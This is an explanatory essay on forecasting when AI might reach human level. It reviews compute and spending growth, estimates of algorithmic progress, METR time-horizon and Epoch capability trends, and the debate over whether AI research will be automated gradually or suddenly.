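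The growth rate mattered more than the distance, even though the distance is so uncertain. Alexander describes the distance from 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering it takes 22 years at 3.6x a year, ending in 2042, but only 12 years at 10.7x, ending in 2032. The distance would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 100,000 to shift the date as much. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model, which also allows AI to speed up AI research, gives 2030 instead of 2043.

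This does not show that 2030 is right. It corrects the rate of progress but keeps Cotra's estimate of the computation required, and there is still little evidence about how much is needed. At Crox's rate, the largest runs of 2026 would be equivalent to about 10<sup>29</sup> operations with 2020 methods. That is past the median of the lifetime anchor, Cotra's lowest estimate, which now looks less likely because AI has not yet transformed the economy. The next-lowest estimate, 10<sup>32</sup>, is still untested.

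Critics also doubt that averaging the anchors means anything. Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computation is a poor guide to what an engineered system needs, and that researchers would find a new approach before the 2050s if the existing one was too slow. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible ones in the middle barely changes the date. In an online response to Alexander, one critic asked why anyone should trust a method's middle estimates when it produces absurd ones at both ends. The critic has a point, since the extremes cancel only because Cotra happened to choose some on each side.

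Later forecasters have kept her unit but estimate the required amount differently. The AI Futures Project, for example, states the requirement for its automated coder in effective compute, but bases the amount on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete rather than on biology.

### What happens if growth slows

Suppose human-level AI needs 10,000 times as much training compute as is used now, with methods unchanged. The wait then depends only on how fast training compute grows.

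| Yearly growth | What would produce it | Years to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | The trend in frontier training runs since 2020 | 5.7 |
| 3.6x | The same trend, once runs stop getting longer | 7.2 |
| 2.5x | The current trend in the computing power of AI chips sold | 10 |
| 1.5x | Constant spending on steadily better chips | 23 |

The second row may apply soon. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4x longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A company that starts later can use better chips and methods and overtake one still finishing a long run. On current trends, runs will reach nine months around 2027. If they then stop getting longer, companies could compensate by using more chips, but they would have to buy them faster.

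Sales of AI computing power are already growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023, but has risen by only 2.5x a year since 2024. Leading companies have outpaced the market because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's working AI compute at roughly 15–20% at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have 80% within five years, and after that they can't grow much faster than the total.

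Keeping up growth of 4x a year would then mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI chips and data centers every year, even as chips improve. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would be $8 trillion in 2030 and $64 trillion in 2033, more than half of what the world now produces. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

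Revenue growth could postpone the problem. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which makes it easier to raise money for the next data center. But no company can triple its revenue every quarter for long, and building AI infrastructure already consumes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies.

Electricity sets a similar limit. The capacity of OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, about tripling each year. At that pace, it would reach around 460 gigawatts in 2030. A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes, so OpenAI alone would use enough electricity for several times the number of homes in the country. OpenAI itself forecasts capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, growth would slow to 2.5x a year. Epoch AI nevertheless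 expects the main trends in training to continue through 2030, and says a gigawatt-scale data center takes only about two years to build.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects slower progress for a different reason. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Companies used to spend so little on this that, by Ord's estimate in October 2025, they had increased it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, which they can't do again. If reinforcement learning now takes half of the budget, another tenfold increase in it would make the whole run 5.5 times as expensive, and another millionfold increase would be unaffordable. Gains from reinforcement learning may continue, since researchers may find ways to use it more efficiently, but companies can no longer greatly increase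 its use with little effect on the total cost.

Two more years of 5x annual growth would cover 1.4 of the four factors of ten. If growth then slowed to 1.5x a year, the other 2.6 would take almost 15 years. A forecaster who measures progress in compute should therefore give human-level AI a higher chance per year before the slowdown than after it. Each year that passes before the slowdown without human-level AI would then push the expected date back.

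All these waits leave out better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving by 3x a year, effective compute would grow by 15x a year at the present pace and by 4.5x a year after the slowdown. A 10,000-fold increase would then take 3.4 years at the present pace and 6.1 years after the slowdown, a much smaller difference than between the 5.7 and 23 years it would take without better algorithms. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so algorithms may improve more slowly when compute does. In November 2025, forecasters combined a model of AI progress with OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030. They estimated that the expected slowdown would delay AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, with longer delays for harder tasks or higher reliability.

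## How fast AI has improved on tests and in efficiency

Forecasts based on effective compute need an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Companies know how much they spend on chips but don't keep a similar record of how much their methods improve, so researchers have to infer the rate from AI systems' test results. Their estimates depend on which tests they use and how they score them.

### The record up to 2013

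In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected evidence on how quickly software had improved in six fields, counting chess and Go as one. She wanted to know how fast AI might improve once machines could work on their own algorithms.

| Field | Pace of improvement | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% a year in competitions | None, since the competitions fix the hardware |
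| Chess | About 50 Elo rating points a year for four decades | About half, very uncertain |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year for three decades | About half |
| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear; computing power rose 10,000-fold |
| Mixed integer programming (optimizing with whole numbers) | Speed roughly doubled each year for some algorithms | None, since the comparison uses the same hardware |
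| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, faster in some vision tasks | Not estimated |

The best chess programs gained 2,000 Elo points over four decades, an average of about 50 a year. Most of the yearly gains were small. A 50-point lead gives an expected score of about 57%, so a program with that lead over the previous year's best would have beaten it only slightly more often than it lost.

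Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware. She estimates that computing power grew 10,000-fold over the previous two decades, so algorithms would have added another factor of between 100 and 10,000, or about 1.3x to 1.6x a year. Cotra assumed 1.3x a year, which is at the low end of that range and is the main reason her forecast was too slow. But the range comes mostly from fields that have little in common with training large neural networks. AI Impacts warns that nobody has updated the findings since 2013, and that machine learning had already sped up by 2017.

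Grace expected her figures to be too high, if anything. Fields become famous because they progress quickly, and what is easy to measure tends to improve faster than what people care about. For example, it is easier to show that a speech recognizer makes fewer errors on a standard recording than that it works in more of the places people want to use it.

She also pointed out that progress which slows down on one scale always speeds up on some other. A translation program that goes from 90% to 91% accuracy gains one point, as does one that goes from 30% to 31%, but the first gain may matter far more to users. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same point about present-day AI. No measure of AI has steps of equal size, the way one degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer. So a claim that AI is "improving exponentially"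 is always about some particular measure.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Most AI benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) are useful for only a year or two. At first every model fails, and soon afterwards every good model gets nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one long scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows

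score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

Different benchmarks can be put on one scale because many models have taken several of them. If GPT-4 and an older model both took an easy test, and GPT-4 and a newer model both took a hard one, the older and newer models can be compared even though they have no test in common. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models in this way. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

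The scores rose fairly steadily, and the method didn't force them to, because it doesn't use release dates or training compute. Among models that set a new record on release, scores rose by about 0.55 units a year. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line that could bend once, the bend came in April 2024, when the slope increased 1.95 times, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with newer data, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The two slopes convert to roughly 8 and 16 points a year. At 16 points a year, the best model in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5, should have scored about 161. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an outside estimate of about 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, but says the estimate is probably a little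 high. Public models therefore seem to have kept improving at the faster rate. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could read the public models this way, but sees a further acceleration in Anthropic's internal version of the index, which includes unreleased models.

The bend in 2024 would be weak evidence by itself. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it produced a false positive 38% of the time. They also concede that no single number can describe a model. For example, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that required looking at images. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

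### How much compute better algorithms save

Ho and colleagues also used their scale to estimate algorithmic progress. They assumed that capability depends on training compute, F, in this way:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The number k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. Improvement that compute could not explain was attributed to algorithms. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

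With k at 0.168, 5x annual growth in training compute adds about 0.27 units of capability a year. On that estimate, compute and algorithms have contributed about equally, much as hardware and software did in the chess and Go programs Grace studied. However, most of the extra compute now comes from higher spending rather than faster chips.

The 6x is only the middle of a very wide range, because k rests on three families of four models each.

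| Model family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

A low k means that extra compute adds little capability. This affects the result in two ways, because algorithms must then have produced more of the improvement, and matching that improvement without them would have taken far more compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

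This uncertainty greatly affects forecasts. If training compute grows 5x a year, effective compute takes 5.7 years to grow 10,000-fold without algorithmic progress, but 1.7 years if algorithmic efficiency also grows 50x a year.

Other estimates are lower. OpenAI's ImageNet result, which Davidson used, is about 1.7x a year, and Crox used 3x. Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose from 6x to 9x a year.

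More data may not settle how fast algorithms improve. Companies adopt better methods and buy more chips at the same time, so it is hard to say which caused an improvement. A new method may also save more compute in a large training run than in a small one, in which case there is no single rate to find. Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, had already noted that people broadly agree algorithms are important, but that it is tricky to say how important.

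### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures them in human working time, which is easier to picture than index points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

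The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. The model usually finishes several times faster. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its results vary widely from one task to another. In METR's tests on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

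| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

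The figures up to Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, when METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR corrected a small statistical mistake in March. The row for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, or close to seven months. For models released since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and for those released since 2024, every 89 days. The 89-day pace multiplies the horizon by 17 in a year, while the seven-month pace multiplies it by 3.3. The growth rate also depends on the tasks. With its old set of tasks, METR had measured a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, rather than 89. The new set lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, which made the trend steeper.

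Some of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring difficulty by task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this easy range in 2024, from GPT-4o's horizon of about 5 minutes in the spring to o1's of about 40 minutes in December. A doubling time measured from 2024 includes that range, so it could overstate how fast models will get through the harder tasks that remain.

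*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the newest measurements. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are worse at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

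### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares kinds of curves by how well they predict results that were not used to fit them. This guards against mistaking an apparent upward bend for acceleration, which is easy to do with any rising series of points. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest models, used it to predict later ones, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. The main score was the prediction error over the following six months. Curves that fit every past fluctuation usually do badly on this test.

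Epoch AI fitted eight candidate trends to ECI, to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, to an index of mathematics tests and to an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The candidates ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, like Roodman's model of the world economy. They also included a line with one bend and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models.

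On every measure except WeirdML, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight-line trend from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, so they showed no acceleration. Models taking WeirdML get only five attempts to submit working code and may not use outside tools, and companies have not trained them for such conditions. If that explains the steady trend, the acceleration on other tests is due in large part to companies training models on the kinds of problems in those tests. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

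The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of coding and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

Reasoning models are also an imperfect explanation, because the bend Ho and colleagues found came several months before them. But with so few record-setting models, the estimated date of the bend could easily be off by that much.

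Several of the upward-bending curves predicted about equally well on any one measure, which is a problem for forecasters. Their forecasts for the next six months are similar, but over five years a pair of straight lines and a hyperbola give very different forecasts. The test shows that progress sped up, but it can't show whether progress is still speeding up.

### Extending the line

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. For a model to complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to grow 167-fold, which is 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take 52 months.

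| Doubling time | 50% success, starting from 12 hours | 80% success, starting from 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Mid-2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 4 months | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |

The last column starts from a one-hour horizon, Todd's figure for the same model at 80% success. That horizon must grow 2,000-fold, which takes 11 doublings.

Noise in the starting point affects the projected date less than the doubling time does, but it still matters. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the projected date is the end of 2028 if we start from 5 hours and autumn 2027 if we start from 66.

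The pace could also change. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast growth since 2024 will end in 2026 or 2027, because companies can no longer scale up reinforcement learning so cheaply. Ord makes the same argument. If the 89-day pace lasted through 2026 and the seven-month pace then returned, models would reach a time horizon of one working year in early 2029. The post argues that at least one of three things must be true: the growth will slow soon, models can get top scores on these tests without being generally intelligent, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s.

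### From a working year to human-level AI

Nobody has established what time horizon would count as human level, so none of the dates in the table is a date for human-level AI. A working year is a guess. People also raise children, run companies and spend decades on a research program. An AI that could do everything people can would have no finite horizon, and steady doubling would never reach that. If the target is finite, making it ten times longer adds 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at the seven-month pace or 10 months at the 89-day pace.

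Many people expect the line to curve upward eventually. The idea, as Todd explains it, is that an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for a task of several weeks should also be able to manage one of several months. A commenter on his article replied that junior programmers who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks are not necessarily ready to lead a million-line project for years. That seems right about people, who need a long time to acquire a senior engineer's judgment, but it is less clear that AI has to acquire skills in the same order.

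METR's tests have also nearly reached the limit of what they can measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its January set of tasks. That set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. Todd guessed that Mythos Preview would have a horizon of around 40 hours at 50% success, which is longer than the longest task in the set. Ho and colleagues think the method behind ECI overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because hardly any model does well on them.

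Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He points out that a computer scores every task, no task involves working with or against anyone else, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR acknowledges most of his points about realism. It found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It also says that its human times are probably longer than the same work would take on the job, because the people it hires have never seen the project before.

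In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam tries to measure this gap using figures AI companies have published about their own research work. At 80% success, he finds a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons he would have predicted from ECI are 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of the gap comes from differences in how fast the humans being timed work. An expert in a particular field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires, so a 16-minute task at OpenAI might count as more than two hours by METR's measure. Removing a factor of ten would still leave a gap of three or four times. If the full 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would postpone the dates in the table by five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's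 figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. Four or five months is a short period, and researchers may give AI harder work as their tools improve, but this objection bears more directly on the rate of progress than the others do.

The appropriate success rate depends on the job. A 50% failure rate may be acceptable to a programmer who can run a test and try again, but not to someone steering a ship. METR expects horizons at different success rates to grow at similar speeds, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so in the past. After Opus 4.6, readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon had returned to slower growth while the 50% horizon rose sharply. One suggestion was that noise had inflated the 50% figures. Naam puts Mythos Preview at about 4 hours on METR's 80% chart, up from one hour for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. That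 makes a lasting slowdown in the 80% horizon look less likely, although Todd had expected 6 hours.

### Why forecasters use the trend anyway

Despite its many faults, the trend line is useful because people have mostly lacked a better way to predict AI progress. Todd points out that the faster trend in ECI began in early 2024, when many people were saying that training ever larger models had hit a wall. Ho and colleagues checked how well someone could have forecast the next year's capabilities by extending the existing trend in September 2024. They deliberately picked the worst moment, just as reasoning models arrived, and the forecast would still have been only slightly too low.

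METR's original trend was also too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025, and a seven-month doubling time predicts about 3.3 hours a year later. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval whose lower end is 5 hours. A four-month doubling time, which METR's staff had raised as a possibility based on a few models from 2024, predicts 8 hours, well inside that interval.

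Trends can also fail. Researchers measured the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT). Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The model did so well that the tests could barely measure it, and the full range is 8 minutes to an hour, but even the low end is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

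Naam thinks the charts badly misrepresent what AI can do at work, but he still calls the people who made them "stunningly accurate" in many of their predictions. These views are compatible because the trend has been a good guide to the next year of results on tests like METR's. A forecaster who bets against it for the coming year should have a specific reason. The forecast that AI will do tasks that take a person a working year depends on much more. It extends the trend by seven doublings, into a range where METR has timed almost nobody, and assumes that success on tasks a computer can grade carries over to work that can't be graded that way.

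## Why automating AI research might take a long time

In AI research, a computer can check whether a program runs, but it can't easily grade a decision to try one idea instead of another. That could make choosing ideas harder to automate than writing code. Many forecasters expect progress to speed up once AI can do both, so their forecasts depend on how long that will take.

Skeptics use a different base rate, which is how quickly machines have taken over other skilled work. This has happened slowly, one task at a time, so skeptics expect AI to take over AI research gradually too, without a sudden jump when a system becomes able to improve itself.

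### Hanson's side of the "foom" debate

Hanson's version of this argument grew out of a long debate with Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog. Yudkowsky warned of a scenario called "foom", in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that nobody can influence what happens after it starts. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that he thought this scenario was possible, but that Yudkowsky and others overestimated its likelihood.

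His main reason is that he thinks intelligence is a large collection of tools, most of them useful for a limited range of problems, rather than one general method that a researcher could discover and perfect. He doubted, for example, that researchers could build a machine to solve all the small, messy problems that insects solve, even though computers may have as much raw power as an insect's brain. If he is right, an AI system that improved itself would have to improve thousands of separate tools, and progress on one would do little to improve the others.

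He supports his expectation of many small advances with citation counts. The most-cited papers in a field get a fairly small share of its citations, and the distribution looks much the same in every field. If a few breakthroughs produced most of the progress, the papers announcing them should collect most of the citations. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives also rose mainly through small gains. But people made the advances in both cases, so neither record shows how quickly small advances would come if machines made them.

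Hanson said he would change his mind if he saw examples of a single innovation greatly improving a system's performance, or signs that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important part of their architecture.

### The base rate for jobs

In the same interview, Hanson said he was interested in tracking the automation of American jobs as a rough proxy for AI progress. *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) does this with 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. In *Automation*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends, so if deep learning were about to put huge numbers of people out of work, the data should already show some trace of it.

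Scholl and Hanson found no such trace. The 25 most useful features of a job explained about 55% of the variation in how automated it was. These features made sense in terms of traditional machinery, and they predicted automation as well at the end of the period as at the beginning. The jobs themselves changed, becoming more suitable for automation. Hanson adds in *No Recent Automation Revolution*, on Overcoming Bias, that the overall level of automation showed no net change, although shifts in how people use words such as "automated" may have hidden one.

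A review in Reason of a book by the futurist Martin Ford suggests why cheaper computers had so little visible effect. Computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years, but the rate at which machines displaced workers had stayed fairly steady. If every job needed about the same computing power, machines would have displaced all workers at nearly the same time. The steady rate suggests jobs differ enormously in how much computing power they need, so each fall in price makes only a few more worth automating. Tasks within AI research could differ in the same way.

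Automation also tends to change a job long before it abolishes it, which the economists Freund and Mann describe as the usual pattern in the historical record. An AI researcher who wrote code by hand in 2019 and supervises coding agents in 2026 is still employed but does very different work.

It is hard to predict a date from this base rate. Extrapolating from twenty years of no net change would imply that the level of automation will never rise. The data also end in 2019, before language models became useful at work, and a few of the 832 job types could have changed quickly without moving the average much. Scholl and Hanson's results are better evidence that an automation revolution had not begun by 2019 than they are for any particular forecast about AI research.

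### Why judgment is harder to automate than code

Skeptics also argue that a researcher's job combines many tasks, and that an AI system could become excellent at one, such as writing experiment code, while remaining poor at another, such as deciding what experiment to run next. Epoch AI has proposed a catalogue that would separate the tasks in AI research in this way, modeled on O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

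Not long ago, some people in the field thought even automating software engineering was a long way off. Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a startup that makes training data for this purpose. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he said that AI models were "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks autonomously. That is no longer true, so the skeptical case now depends mostly on tasks that require judgment.

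Judgment is hard to train because good feedback is scarce. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* points out that the AI systems that most exceed human performance, such as AlphaGo, trained in environments where the game was the entire world. A Go program learns who won at the end of every game and can play millions of games. Someone who chooses a research direction may wait months for a result, and if the result is bad, they may not know whether the idea or the execution was at fault. A company that ran 100 three-month projects at a time would get only 400 results a year.

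In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Africa, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a similar divide in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. He argues that AI is rapidly taking over technical execution, but people still have to turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which ones matter. He thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. He was writing in March 2026, so his forecast runs only to September 2027 and is far more modest than Hanson's.

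### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this divide by giving AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data.

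Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models, and additional credit for experiments. The agents had full access to the web but couldn't look up the answers, because nobody had published them. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical obstacle they couldn't get past was a bug in the software that ran them. This surprised the study's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors.

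But the graders scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Africa, who graded one of them, called its methodological choices "bizarre". The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the original authors', then abandoned them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction.

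Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two questions are a tiny sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, might have preferred their own approaches, and were coauthors of the study. Kapoor and another coauthor, Narayanan, had previously argued that AI would transform the economy slowly, though they published the reviews so that others could check the verdicts. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

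The agents could ask another AI system to review each draft. In fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. But if AI can recognize bad research before it can produce good research, developers could use its reviews as training feedback instead of waiting months to learn whether an idea was good, which would weaken the skeptics' case.

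### Amdahl's law

Suppose that AI takes over most of a researcher's work but not the judgment. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed for computers that split up a calculation, gives the resulting speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that get faster, and *s* is how many times faster those tasks get. If a project takes 100 hours and tasks that took 80 of those hours become instant, 20 hours remain, so the project goes five times faster. If tasks that took 95 hours become instant, five hours remain and the project goes 20 times faster.

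| Share of the work that gets faster | Speed-up if that share becomes instant | Speed-up if that share becomes 8 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.8x |
| 80% | 5x | 3.3x |
| 95% | 20x | 5.9x |
| 99% | 100x | 7.5x |
| 100% | No limit | 8x |

The last column is relevant because Anthropic said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. (His own models put the gain from coding agents at more than twofold, though some of his colleagues disagree.)

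Anthropic says it has encountered Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produced so much code that the people reviewing it became the bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* summarizes a later company study, which found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% the following spring. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who describes "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

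The law supports a slow forecast less than it first appears to. Suppose AI takes over another 10% of the original work every year and does that work instantly. Research goes twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight and ten times as fast after nine. After ten years, no human tasks remain to limit the speed. Automation proceeds at a steady rate, but most of the speed-up comes at the end. So even if Hanson is right that AI will take over research piece by piece, the pace of research could still jump.

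The calculation also assumes that researchers keep working the same way. Someone who used to spend a week choosing the best of ten experiments might now run all ten, which takes less judgment. The supply of computing power for experiments limits how far that can go. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that new algorithms may also get harder to find.

### Why AI research might not be like other jobs

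People who expect faster automation mostly object that jobs in general are the wrong reference class. AI research differs from most jobs partly because much of it consists of writing code whose results a computer can check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which AI systems must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

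According to *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, AI systems have completed software projects that would take a person 3 to 12 months, as long as success was easy to verify and the work needed few new ideas. The systems write their own tests and revise the program until it passes. In response, the forecaster whose views the paper summarizes raised the chance of AI matching people at AI research by 2028 to 30%. That leaves a 70% chance that it takes longer, presumably because so much research is harder to verify or needs more new ideas.

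AI companies also have an unusual incentive to automate this job. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that every serious competitor is trying to automate AI research first, because success would help with everything else. Probably few of the jobs in Scholl and Hanson's data have attracted that much effort. Adoption should be quicker too, since the people who build the tools also use them and don't need a regulator's permission to let an agent run an experiment. But the same essay also gives a reason to expect gradual progress. If companies are already pushing this hard, they have probably taken the easy gains, including any large ones. On this view, a sudden jump is more likely in jobs that AI companies have neglected.

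*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* rejects the base rate. It argues that science makes progress by explaining mechanisms, not by assuming that the future will resemble the past, so a trend doesn't constrain what happens next unless we know what causes it. That is a reasonable objection to applying the record of 832 jobs directly to AI research. But it doesn't give us grounds to forecast faster automation, because nobody has a good account of the mechanism behind research judgment.

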